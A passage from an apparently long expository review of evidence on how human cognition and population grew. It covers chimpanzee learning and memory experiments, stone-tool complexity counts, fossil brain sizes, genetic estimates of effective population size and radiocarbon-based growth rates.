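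In three months, none of the chimpanzees worked this out, although many of the recordings from that period were later stolen, so the researchers relied partly on their own observations. They then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups to use the machine. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions, 14 others learned the skill, all after watching at least nine successful attempts. The order in which they learned fitted a model based on who had watched whom far better than one in which they learned independently. One female, however, watched 406 successful attempts and never solved it.

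This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from each other what they fail to invent within three months. It shows one ingredient of cumulative culture but not accumulation itself, because the chimpanzees learned a finished solution and did not need to improve it. The result does not hold for every skill, according to the title of another study, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, van Leeuwen says humans are much more inclined than chimpanzees to learn socially and readily adopt behaviour that seems to serve no purpose.

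Accumulation may not require copying know-how. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe an experiment in which homing pigeons found increasingly efficient routes as newcomers repeatedly replaced experienced birds. But a flight path can only improve until it is nearly straight, while computers keep improving because each improvement makes new ones possible. Reindl and colleagues note that this open-endedness may separate human culture from animal culture. A three-stage puzzle box cannot test for it, because both children and chimpanzees run out of things to discover.

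If open-endedness is the important difference, a small change in how well a species learns could eventually produce a huge difference in what it knows. The gap between modern technology and a chimpanzee's termite-fishing stick would then be a poor measure of the gap between individual minds.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

A chimpanzee outperformed adult humans in a famous memory experiment, reported in Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). The chimpanzees first learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared briefly at random positions before white squares covered them. Participants then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, too little time to look around the screen.

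Nine university students did worse as the display time got shorter. A young chimpanzee, Ayumu, did about equally well at every display time and clearly beat the students at the two shortest. His mother, Ai, scored below the human average. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees can have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

The students had each done one session of 50 trials, whereas Ayumu had done many. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice at the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79%. This refutes the claim that Ayumu's score was beyond human reach, though two people are too few to show what humans typically achieve.

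Scores on such tasks also reflect more than memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* found that chimpanzees did worse with longer sequences even when the numerals stayed visible, so part of their difficulty was with the number order itself. In an experiment without numerals, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. They performed like seven-year-old children, according to the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*. But the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* adds that, unlike humans, they did not use search strategies to make the task easier. Chimpanzees also do much worse than two-year-olds at learning from a demonstration.

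### A difference of kind or degree

Charles Darwin wrote that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. In their view, many animals can learn relations they perceive directly, such as two objects looking alike, but only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

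Much of the dispute concerns a matching task. An animal sees a pair of objects, and has to choose another identical pair if the two are identical or another mismatched pair if they differ. Several species have passed versions of this test, which seems to involve reasoning about relations. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how much variety each display contains. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people matched displays of 16 icons. When the researchers cut the first display in each trial to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognized "same" but fell to chance on "different". This would be expected if they were judging variety, because two different icons contain little of it.

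In a commentary published with the article, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming describe rhesus monkeys that learned to tell "same" from "different" with six icons and stayed accurate with two. Yet rhesus monkeys failed the matching task even after thousands of trials, while chimpanzees with symbol training passed it. Thompson and Flemming argue that the monkeys should have passed too if judging variety were enough. This evidence suggests an important difference between monkeys and chimpanzees, not only between chimpanzees and humans.

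Another critic, Edward Wasserman, complained that Penn and colleagues had rejected every existing test without saying what would count as success. Penn and colleagues responded by proposing experiments that require no language. Wasserman also thought they contradicted themselves by arguing that human and animal minds differ in kind while describing a difference in the degree to which those minds resemble a symbol-processing system.

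Their answer removes much of the apparent conflict with evolution. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between species alive today. They accept that abilities evolved along a continuum, and that there would be no gap if every organism that had ever lived were still alive. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that the gap looks wide mainly because all of our closest relatives died out. It would have been much narrower 40,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were still alive, and it would widen again if the great apes disappeared, even if human minds did not change.

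A discontinuity between living species is therefore different from a jump above a past trend. Penn and colleagues could be right about the size of the gap even if it evolved in small steps.

The number of differences matters more for judging how sudden the change was. Penn and colleagues trace most of the gap to a single ability. The philosophers Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers reply that understanding other minds, physics and grammar probably requires several distinct learning mechanisms. A single new ability could plausibly have transformed many kinds of thought at about the same time, whereas several mechanisms would more likely have evolved at different times, making a sudden change less likely.

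External symbol systems may account for some of the gap. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, finds the evidence for a gap convincing but asks whether such systems, rather than unaided minds, produce it. An experiment described in *The Evolution of Intelligence* gives this some support. Chimpanzees had to choose the smaller of two amounts of food to receive the larger. Those that had learned number symbols failed when they could see the food but succeeded when symbols replaced it.

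### Why nobody can say how many times cleverer humans are

Even perfect experiments would not show how quickly cognition changed, because cognitive ability has no natural unit. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres is three times as large as one of 450, but a test score three times as high does not mean three times the cognitive ability, because scores depend on which questions the researcher asks and how many are hard.

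Suppose, for example, that the chimpanzees' scores in the study by Herrmann and colleagues represent the common ancestor and the children's scores represent modern humans. The doubling-time formula then gives very different doubling times for the same participants.

| Measure | Children | Chimpanzees | Ratio | Doubling time over six million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social tasks, share correct | 74% | 36% | 2.1 | 5.8 million years |
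| Social tasks, correct answers per wrong answer | 2.8 | 0.56 | 5.1 | 2.6 million years |
| Social learning, share correct | 86% | 10% | 8.6 | 1.9 million years |
| Quantities, share correct | 67% | 68% | 0.99 | No growth |

The first two rows describe the same responses. Children are about twice as good by the share of correct answers and five times as good by the ratio of correct answers to mistakes, and neither figure is the true ratio. The tests can rank the groups on a task, but "twice as clever" has no fixed meaning, so a doubling time for cleverness has no fixed meaning either.

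Tests also have floors and ceilings. All three species scored at least 85% when they had to remember where a reward was, so a harder memory test might have revealed differences between them. Apes scored so low on social learning that the test cannot show whether they were close to succeeding. If an ability rose steadily over a million years, scores on a difficult test would stay near zero for most of that time, climb quickly as the ability passed the level needed to pass, and then flatten out near 100%. Scores on AI benchmarks can also seem to jump in this way while the underlying ability improves steadily.

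Age and upbringing add to the uncertainty. The children in the physical tasks were toddlers. Adults would have scored much higher, but they have had years of schooling and culture. Testing young children reduces that influence without removing it. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Penn and colleagues disagree, arguing that language and culture can't fully explain the difference. A decisive experiment would require raising children in isolation, which would be unethical.

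Living species also provide only two endpoints. The path from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to modern humans could have been, for example, a steady climb, a series of steps or a late leap. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the crucial social skills had probably not yet developed in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. They infer this from how fast its brain grew in childhood and from the lack of clear cultural differences between groups. Even if they are right, the skills could have emerged slowly or quickly over the following million years or more.

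### Estimating the abilities of extinct primates

*The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) used fossil skulls to estimate how general ability evolved in primates. It started with scores for 68 living species, based on counts of published field observations of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and deception. Species with larger brains tended to have higher scores, so the researchers used that relationship and the primate family tree to estimate scores for 68 extinct species. They concluded that general ability evolved in bursts, with the largest increase after the human and chimpanzee lineage split from the gorilla lineage about ten million years ago.

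An older method, which Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues review, makes the logic easier to see. In 1999, Michael Beran and colleagues tested how well 116 primates could adapt when a cue that had signalled a reward stopped doing so. From the results, they derived a formula for estimating the scores of extinct hominins:

score = 0.05 × cranial capacity in cubic centimetres − 7.2

The formula gives a score of 15.3 for a brain of 450 cubic centimetres and 60.3 for one of 1,350. The score rises about fourfold while brain volume triples, but only because the formula subtracts 7.2. Any brain smaller than 144 cubic centimetres gets a negative score, so the zero point is arbitrary and the ratio means little. The formula is also based on nonhuman primates, whose brains are all much smaller than a modern human's.

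Such estimates cannot show whether cognition kept pace with brain size. Beran's formula assumes that it did, so the estimated scores must rise as gradually or as suddenly as brain size does. The newer method has the same weakness, although its use of the family tree ties the estimates less rigidly to brain size. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates agree with scores of the kind Beran used, but this is weak confirmation for extinct species, because both sets of numbers depend on skull size.

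Research on living primates gives a reason to doubt the assumption that brain size tracks cognitive ability. An earlier analysis, which Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite, estimated that general ability changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per million years and brain size by close to zero. If ability can change that much faster than brain volume, skull measurements could fail to reflect much of the change. Beran's formula would also place the small-brained *Homo floresiensis* slightly below a typical *Australopithecus*, regardless of what tools it made.

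## Stone tools and other artefacts: when human behaviour changed

Artefacts show more directly than skulls what extinct hominins could do. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, about half a million years older than the first known *Homo*. Later hominins left chipped stone, and eventually ornaments, drawings and buildings. Archaeologists use these artefacts to date changes in behaviour, and some also use them to date changes in the mind.

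### From an object to an ability

Haidle (2014) points out in *Building a bridge* that nobody can study the cognition of fossil humans directly, so archaeologists need arguments that connect their finds to it. *What Early Sapiens Cognition Can Teach Us* describes the usual method as a kind of reverse engineering. An archaeologist starts with an artefact, reconstructs the steps from gathering the raw material to using the finished object, and then asks what mental abilities those steps required, such as working memory or focused attention. A bow, for example, is useless without a string and arrows, so its maker has to work on several parts with a later use in mind.

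This reasoning is fairly safe when the artefact exists, because whoever made it must have been able to, given whatever help they had from others. A missing artefact is much weaker evidence. Hominins may have lacked the ability, but they may also have had no need for the object or made it from something that rotted, or archaeologists may not have dug in the right place.

*Searching for the earliest archaeological record* notes that living primates make the vast majority of their tools from perishable materials such as wood, leaves and grasses. Even stone tools, which last extremely well, are probably older than the oldest known examples. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the ages of known sites to estimate that hominins first flaked stone about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the tools found at Lomekwi.

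Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined what present-day African foragers make and use. These foragers have the same minds as everyone else but would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour, partly because they move often and favour materials that decay. Populations also choose different materials, so Stibbard-Hawkes warns that one group can leave far more behind than another without any difference in cognition.

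### The human revolution and its critics

The archaeologist Richard Klein is the best-known defender of an abrupt change. He argued that people with largely modern skeletons lived in Africa for a long time without behaving in fully modern ways. In his account, they began to make art, ornaments, shaped bone tools and more varied toolkits about 50,000 years ago, and soon spread across Eurasia. Klein suggested that a genetic mutation had reorganized the brain without enlarging it, perhaps making fully modern language possible. Many archaeologists called this change the human revolution.

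The idea fits Europe well. Musical instruments, figurines, personal ornaments and more specialized tools appear there in large numbers from about 42,000 years ago. But modern humans migrated to Europe from elsewhere, so the record there may show when these behaviours arrived rather than how quickly they developed.

In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks found that many supposedly revolutionary behaviours were tens of thousands of years older in Africa, including blade-making, bone tools, fishing, long-distance exchange and the use of pigments. These behaviours appeared at different times and in places far apart. McBrearty and Brooks interpreted this as evidence that people developed the set of behaviours gradually and later carried it out of Africa.

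Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the evidence again in *The revolution that still isn't* (2023). They agreed that there was no single threshold, but also rejected steady accumulation across Africa. Innovations appeared in some regions and not others, lasted for different lengths of time and sometimes vanished, and there were long periods with little change. This pattern is evidence against both a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago and a smooth, gradual rise.

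### Counting the steps in toolmaking

Lists of modern behaviours depend on what an archaeologist chooses to include. Paige and Perreault (2024) wanted to know when toolmaking began to depend on cumulative culture. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, they counted the different techniques in toolmaking sequences, using this one measure for the whole period.

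Their list has 33 possible techniques, which they call procedural units. Toolmakers usually strike flakes from a larger stone, the core. Hitting it with a hard hammer counts as one unit, turning it between blows as another, and heating the stone to make it easier to flake as a third. Each technique is coded only as present or absent, so repeating it does not raise the score. Paige and Perreault based this coding on published descriptions and used written rules to keep their decisions consistent (*A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, 2023).

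For comparison, they needed to know how complex a technology could become without cumulative culture. Their baselines came from the tools of other primates, experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers, and stones flaked at random. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, an earlier version of the research, shows how the counting works:

- Chimpanzees cracking nuts use a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two units.
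- In the random-flaking experiment, a person repeatedly chose a suitable striking point at random and removed a flake, without planning a final shape. This produced a sequence of five units, and some of the stones resembled handaxes.
- Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped sticks to fish for termites. Making and repairing one takes up to six units.

The 2024 study covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. The table combines its figures with those in ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

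| Period | Procedural units per sequence |
|---|---|
| Baselines without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Tools were significantly more complex than the baselines only in the last period. Paige and Perreault concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. That is about twice as long ago as the origin of *Homo sapiens* and twelve times as long ago as Klein's revolution.

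In an earlier version, Paige used similar evidence but dated the point when hominins passed the baselines much earlier, to about 1.8 million years ago. A sequence from that time had seven units, one more than the termite-fishing sticks. This older date is for the first sequence above the baselines, whereas the younger one is for when sequences as a group were clearly above them.

The highest count rose from 4 to 7 over 1.2 million years, a doubling time of about 1.5 million years. It then rose from 7 to 18 in about 600,000 years, a doubling time of about 440,000 years. By this measure, toolmaking changed more than three times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, and much faster than brain volume, which took about 1.9 million years to double. But the highest count tends to rise with the number of sites, and recent sites are much more common. Of the 56 sequences in Paige's earlier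 sample, 44 were less than 770,000 years old.

Paige tested whether this imbalance could affect the date of the speed-up, using a model that assumed a single change from slow to fast accumulation. With the original data, the model gave a 90% probability that the change happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. Paige then added plausible errors to the dates and counts, and thinned out the recent sites to match the older ones. The range widened to nearly the whole 3.3 million years, although the most likely dates still fell within the past million. The evidence that later tools were more complex is therefore much stronger than the evidence for when complexity began to increase faster.

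The dataset also has no sites from South America, West Africa or most of Asia. Archaeologists tend to describe the most sophisticated tools in detail and neglect simple ones, which probably makes some collections look more complex than they were.

Other evidence points to an early change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It cites tools that modern volunteers struggle to learn to make just by watching, including stone points attached to wooden handles. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed how people would have had to teach 103 prehistoric skills and customs. They concluded that hominins could explain things to each other by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gestures and speech. They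 identified the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago as a tipping point for modern language. These estimates rely on archaeologists' judgements about what would have been hard to learn, and Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that their own upbringing could bias them.

The typical toolmaking sequence barely lengthened when farming began. In Paige's sample, the median was five units before about 800,000 years ago, 10 from then until the end of the last ice age, and 11.5 in the past 12,000 years. Stone tools were by then a shrinking part of technology, and a list of 33 ways to work stone does not cover inventions such as ploughs, written contracts and steam engines.

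### Skulls and artefacts side by side

In *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, Weber (2023) sees a more abrupt pattern. He plotted the cranial capacities of 193 fossils from 7.3 million to 10,000 years ago and fitted three connected straight lines, using software to estimate where the slope changed. The estimates were 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago. Average growth was about 25 cubic centimetres per million years before the first change, 431 between the two changes and 1,765 after the second.

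Weber matches these dates to two leaps in behaviour. The first brought handaxes about 1.8 million years ago, the use of fire and the first migrations out of Africa. The second brought symbols, starting with hints of ornaments 130,000 to 115,000 years ago and followed by an ochre drawing from South Africa about 73,000 years ago and the figurines and instruments of Ice Age Europe. (A third leap, which he thinks is beginning now, is deliberate genetic engineering.)

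The brain data show no sudden jumps in size. Weber's three lines join end to end, so his model can detect only changes in growth rate. The second change is poorly dated, with a standard error of 64,000 years. This change is hard to explain as growth within our own species, because Weber reports that the average *Homo sapiens* brain shrank from 1,536 cubic centimetres between 200,000 and 76,000 years ago to 1,474 between 75,000 and 27,000 years ago. The steep third line may partly reflect which species left the fossils, since most of the later fossils are from large-brained Neanderthals and modern humans.

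The match with behaviour is even looser. Weber did not test it statistically, and he says there is no scale for comparing a handaxe with an ivory figurine. He also concedes that calling something a leap is subjective. An archaeologist 40,000 years from now would probably see the past century's advances in computing and genetics as one giant leap, even though they came in many small steps.

### Why one date for becoming human misleads

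Foley (2016), in *Mosaic evolution and the pattern of transitions in the hominin lineage*, instead dates many human traits separately. He describes the result as mosaic evolution, in which different traits change at different times. New hominin species appeared in 12 of the 14 half-million-year periods he examined, and the most distinctive ones were spread between seven million and 200,000 years ago.

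Foley does find three phases of more concentrated change. The first, in the Pliocene (about 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago), mainly affected how hominins walked and how far they ranged. The second, from about 3.5 to 1.5 million years ago, brought stone tools, more meat, larger brains and slower childhood development. The third, within the past 500,000 years, mainly affected cognition and culture. He cautions against treating the phases as equivalent, because the first two each lasted more than a million years. Either of those could contain several transitions like the third that no one could tell apart.

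The dates below, mostly from Weber's review, show how much depends on the choice of trait.

| Change | Approximate years ago |
|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million |
| Faster brain growth | 2.1 million |
| Handaxes | 1.8 million |
| Toolmaking clearly above the baselines | 600,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* faces | 315,000 |
| Regular use of fire | 300,000 |
| First hints of ornaments | 130,000 |
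| Rounded, modern-looking braincases | 100,000 |
| Abstract drawing | 73,000 |
| Figurines and musical instruments | 42,000 |
| Writing | 5,500 |

People can make human origins look ancient and gradual by starting with stone tools, or recent and sudden by starting with figurines. Foley finds no "breakthrough moment" among these changes. He adds that any breakthrough to a species that dominates the planet may have happened only in the past 10,000 years.

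### Three explanations for the lag

Brains reached modern size long before much of the behaviour that archaeologists call modern. *Homo sapiens* had brains at least as large as today's by 76,000 years ago, more than 30,000 years before the European figurines and 70,000 years before writing. Neanderthals had similarly large brains, and Paige found no significant difference between their toolmaking sequences (median 10.5 units) and those of modern humans from before 12,000 years ago (median 10 units). But the comparison included only six Neanderthal and 11 modern human sequences, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

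Klein proposes that the brain changed in a way that left no trace in skulls. This is possible but hard to test, and the existing evidence points to earlier dates. Braincases had become rounded by about 100,000 years ago. Neanderthals shared the human form of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech, and Foley says this may mean that spoken communication predates the split between the two lineages. A beneficial mutation should also have lasting effects, but some modern behaviours appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago and then disappeared for a time.

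That pattern of loss is easier to explain if culture depends on how many people can learn from each other. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas simulated groups whose members learned skills from one another. Complex skills accumulated when groups were dense or exchanged enough migrants, and could decay otherwise. Using genetic estimates of past populations, they calculated that Europe 45,000 years ago had about the same population density as sub-Saharan Africa when modern behaviour first appeared there. On this view, behaviour could change at different times in different regions without the brain changing.

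Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that such models link population to complexity only under implausible assumptions about how people learn, and that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological evidence and studies of living societies. Experiments have not resolved the disagreement. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, some show that group size affects whether people can maintain a complex technology, but they do not test whether group size makes technology more complex. Scerri and Will still give population size and contact an important role, alongside other causes.

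The third possibility is that much of the lag is an illusion, because older artefacts have had more time to decay and older sites more time to erode. This probably makes early behaviour look simpler than it was, but it does not seem to explain the whole lag. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether preservation could account for the rapid increase in symbolic artefacts after 45,000 years ago and concluded that people really had begun producing more of them. But this need not mean that people's abilities had increased, as Stibbard-Hawkes's foragers show.

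These explanations can all be partly true. The population explanation accounts for the repeated appearance and loss of skills better than a single mutation does, but its critics have shown that the size of the effect is uncertain. Poor preservation probably exaggerates a real lag. A late neural change remains possible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

### Behaviour as a measure of individual ability

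Because of the lag, a change in artefacts cannot show when individual minds changed. What people make depends on their own abilities, on what they can learn from others and on what they need. Writing spread without any known increase in brain size, and people can learn to read without inventing an alphabet. *Materiality, Agency and Evolution of Lithic Technology* suggests that living among more and different objects may have led to the achievements of Ice Age Europe, which are usually explained by a new cognitive capacity that produced those objects.

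Artefacts show the minimum ability of the people who made them, but not the maximum, and they are even weaker evidence of how quickly that ability evolved. A drawing on a stone from South Africa shows that someone could draw 73,000 years ago, and many earlier people whose drawings have not survived probably could too. If individual ability had stopped changing 100,000 years ago, the archaeological record could still contain everything from the first figurines to the first cities.

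The argument from human origins therefore depends on which explanation is correct. If Klein is right, a small change in individual brains had a large and rapid effect on behaviour, much as the argument requires. If larger and better-connected populations caused the change, an abrupt rise in artefacts is evidence about how groups accumulate knowledge, and individual minds need not have changed.

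## Genes, dates and censuses: how the human population grew

Population has a natural unit, unlike cognitive ability, but nobody counted people for nearly all of human history. Researchers estimate early numbers from three kinds of evidence. Genetic diversity in living people gives a rough size for the ancestral population over the past million years or more. Radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites show how human activity rose and fell over roughly the past 15,000 years. Historians reconstruct totals from old censuses, tax records and settlement sizes, and for earlier periods from guesses about how many people the land could feed.

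### Estimating numbers from genes

Geneticists estimate effective population size, the size of an idealized breeding population that would show the observed genetic diversity. Peede, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just Ne Ne-More*, explain the reasoning. Everyone carries two copies of most stretches of DNA, and both copies descend from a single copy in some past ancestor. In a small population, the two lines of descent tend to meet sooner, because there are fewer possible ancestors. If mating is random and the number of breeders (Nₑ) stays constant, the lines meet 2Nₑ generations ago on average. Mutations build up along both lines in the meantime, so:

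share of DNA positions that differ = 2 × 2Nₑ × mutation rate = 4 × Nₑ × mutation rate

Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, use a genetic diversity of 0.0008, close to the average across 26 human populations. Their simulations use a mutation rate of 1.25 per 100 million positions per generation. Together these give an effective size of 16,000. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* assumes a mutation rate twice as high, which would give 8,000 for the same diversity.

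Population sizes estimated from genetic diversity are not head counts. More than eight billion people are alive today, but their genetic diversity is what a population of around 10,000 breeders would show. With an effective population size of 10,000 and 25 years per generation, two copies of a gene trace back to a common ancestor 500,000 years ago on average. Most human diversity is therefore much older than farming, and recent population growth has had little time to affect it.

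Some methods estimate how effective size changed over time. If many stretches of a person's DNA trace back to ancestors in the same period, the population was probably small then. The Khoisan study applied this to 14 genomes and found a decline from 2 million to 500,000 years ago, a recovery by 200,000 years ago and another decline between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The last decline left the ancestors of the Khoisan, from southern Africa, at 74% of their earlier peak, but those of Europeans and Asians at only 8 or 9%. With the lower mutation rate, all these dates and sizes would double, but effective size would still not have grown steadily.

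The curve may reflect how the population was divided rather than how large it was. If a population splits into groups that rarely interbreed, Cousins and colleagues note, lines of descent take longer to meet, just as they would in a larger population. For any history of changing size, there is a history of splitting and merging, with no change in size, that produces the same rates of meeting. To tell the two apart, they used information about how these rates change between neighbouring stretches of DNA. In their best model, two ancestral groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago. The group that contributed roughly 80% of modern ancestry went through a severe bottleneck, a period of very low numbers, just after the split.

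### The disputed crash 900,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, proposed a different and more severe crash. From the genomes of 3,154 living people, they inferred that human ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals from 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. Their program, FitCoal, takes counts of rare, intermediate and common genetic variants and searches for the population history that best reproduces those counts.

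Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argue that the crash is probably a statistical artefact. Hu and colleagues detected the crash in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from the most closely related African groups less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should have affected the ancestors of both.

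Deng and colleagues also tested FitCoal on simulated genomes. They used another program, mushi, to construct a history with only a mild decline that would leave almost the same tally of variants as the severe crash, then simulated genomes from that history. Relate and MSMC2 roughly recovered the mild decline from these genomes, but FitCoal produced a sharp crash. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that the crash model also fits real genomes worse than a model without a crash.

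Members of the original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal's predicted tally matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's was off by a factor of about 100. When the simulated genomes contained a crash, FitCoal found it and mushi did not. The team also reports no significant difference between the crashes it infers for African and non-African populations.

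This reply answers part of the criticism. If mushi is inaccurate, the alternative history that Deng and colleagues built with it may match the evidence less well than they thought. But their main complaint was that FitCoal can infer a crash when none happened, and its ability to detect a real crash does not rule that out. The poorer fit that Cousins and Durvasula found is a separate objection.

Fossils cannot yet settle whether the population crashed. Ashton and Stringer (2023), in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, note that fossils and artefacts from this period are sparse and that ancient DNA does not survive from so long ago. Archaeologists have pointed to fossils of about this age in Kenya, Ethiopia, Europe and China as evidence against a global crash. The original team replies that hominins in Eurasia may have left no living descendants.

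A less extreme fall is also possible. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* estimates that the effective population size dropped from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. If the population had always been 10,000, about 2% of the DNA regions examined should trace back more than two million years, but 19% did.

### Whether early humans stood out by numbers

Chimpanzees are a useful comparison because the same calculation works for them. Fischer, Prüfer and colleagues (2011), in *Bonobos Fall within the Genomic Variation of Chimpanzees*, sequenced 15 regions of DNA from 58 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos. The human row uses the figures above.

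| Population | DNA positions that differ | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Central chimpanzees | 0.24% | 35,400 |
| Eastern chimpanzees | 0.21% | 23,400 |
| Nigerian-Cameroonian chimpanzees | 0.20% | 22,400 |
| Bonobos | 0.09% | 11,100 |
| Western chimpanzees | 0.08% | 8,900 |
| Humans | 0.08% | 8,000 to 16,000 |

The middle column is the safer comparison, because it does not depend on a mutation rate. Humans are about as diverse as western chimpanzees, the least diverse of the four chimpanzee populations, and a third as diverse as central chimpanzees.

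For most of the Pleistocene, the epoch from about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago, this evidence does not show that the human lineage was unusually numerous. The ancestors of central chimpanzees probably had the largest effective population size of any African ape, human ancestors included. Effective size is a poor guide to head counts, since splitting into separate groups can inflate it in chimpanzees as much as in humans. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that larger brains soon produced a population boom.

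By the end of the Pleistocene, humans had reached Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees remained in the forests and woodlands of tropical Africa. Even so, a common estimate of four million people at the start of farming works out to only about one person for every 30 square kilometres of ice-free land.

### Foragers and farmers in the radiocarbon record

Genetic methods blur changes that took only a few thousand years, so they are a poor guide to how farming affected population. Radiocarbon dating gives much finer detail. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal from an old hearth. More people leave more hearths, so if archaeologists have dated enough of them, the number of dates from each century should roughly track the population.

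Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Because each date has a margin of error, they spread each one over the range of years it could represent and added up the results. They also corrected for the greater loss of older material. They found that the population grew by about 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling roughly every 1,700 years.

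The people of Wyoming and Colorado were foragers throughout. People in Europe were farming or taking it up over much of the same period, but radiocarbon dates there gave about the same long-term growth rate. Dates from Australia did too, as did a separate set of world population estimates that doesn't use radiocarbon. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise the long-term growth rate, and suggested that the climate or something in human biology kept it nearly constant. Robert Kelly went further in Wyoming Public Media's *UW Archeologists Co-Author Study Challenging Common Knowledge On Population Growth*, suggesting that the only big change in human demographic history may have come in the 19th century.

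Such slow growth requires a very close balance between births and deaths. Using survival rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculated that women needed to have 4.11 children on average to sustain this growth. An average of 4.15 would have doubled the growth rate. Yet skeletons suggest that women had about two more children each as societies took up farming, so deaths must have risen almost as much, or the increase must have been brief.

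Other researchers do find that population growth changed after farming began. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) looked at the proportion of young people among skeletons in European cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. Both the skeletons and the radiocarbon dates showed faster growth after farming arrived. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a marked change in growth in southern Japan about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming there.

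The length of the period studied explains much of the disagreement. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean. Activity there began to rise 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and declined for about a thousand years. A study of the first few centuries would find a boom, which a study of several millennia would average with the decline. Zahid and colleagues themselves found short-term rates of growth and decline more than ten times the long-term average.

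Radiocarbon counts also have biases. *A model of long-term population growth* lists uneven sampling, uneven preservation and irregularities in the curve that converts measurements into calendar years. The correction for lost material gives a 13,000-year-old date about 2.4 times the weight of a 6,000-year-old one, but without it the estimated annual growth rate would still be only about 0.05%.

Even if Zahid and colleagues are right, population growth still accelerated, but earlier. There were about one billion people in 1800. Projecting back from there at 0.04% a year gives about nine million people 12,000 years ago, which is plausible, but only two people 50,000 years ago. Growth must have been much slower for most of the time before 12,000 years ago. On this reading, it sped up by the end of the last ice age, among foragers as well as the ancestors of farmers.

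### How many people there were

The usual estimate of the world's population at the start of farming is about four million, though published estimates range from roughly one million to ten million. The estimate for 1800, about one billion, is much more certain. Today's population is about 8.3 billion.

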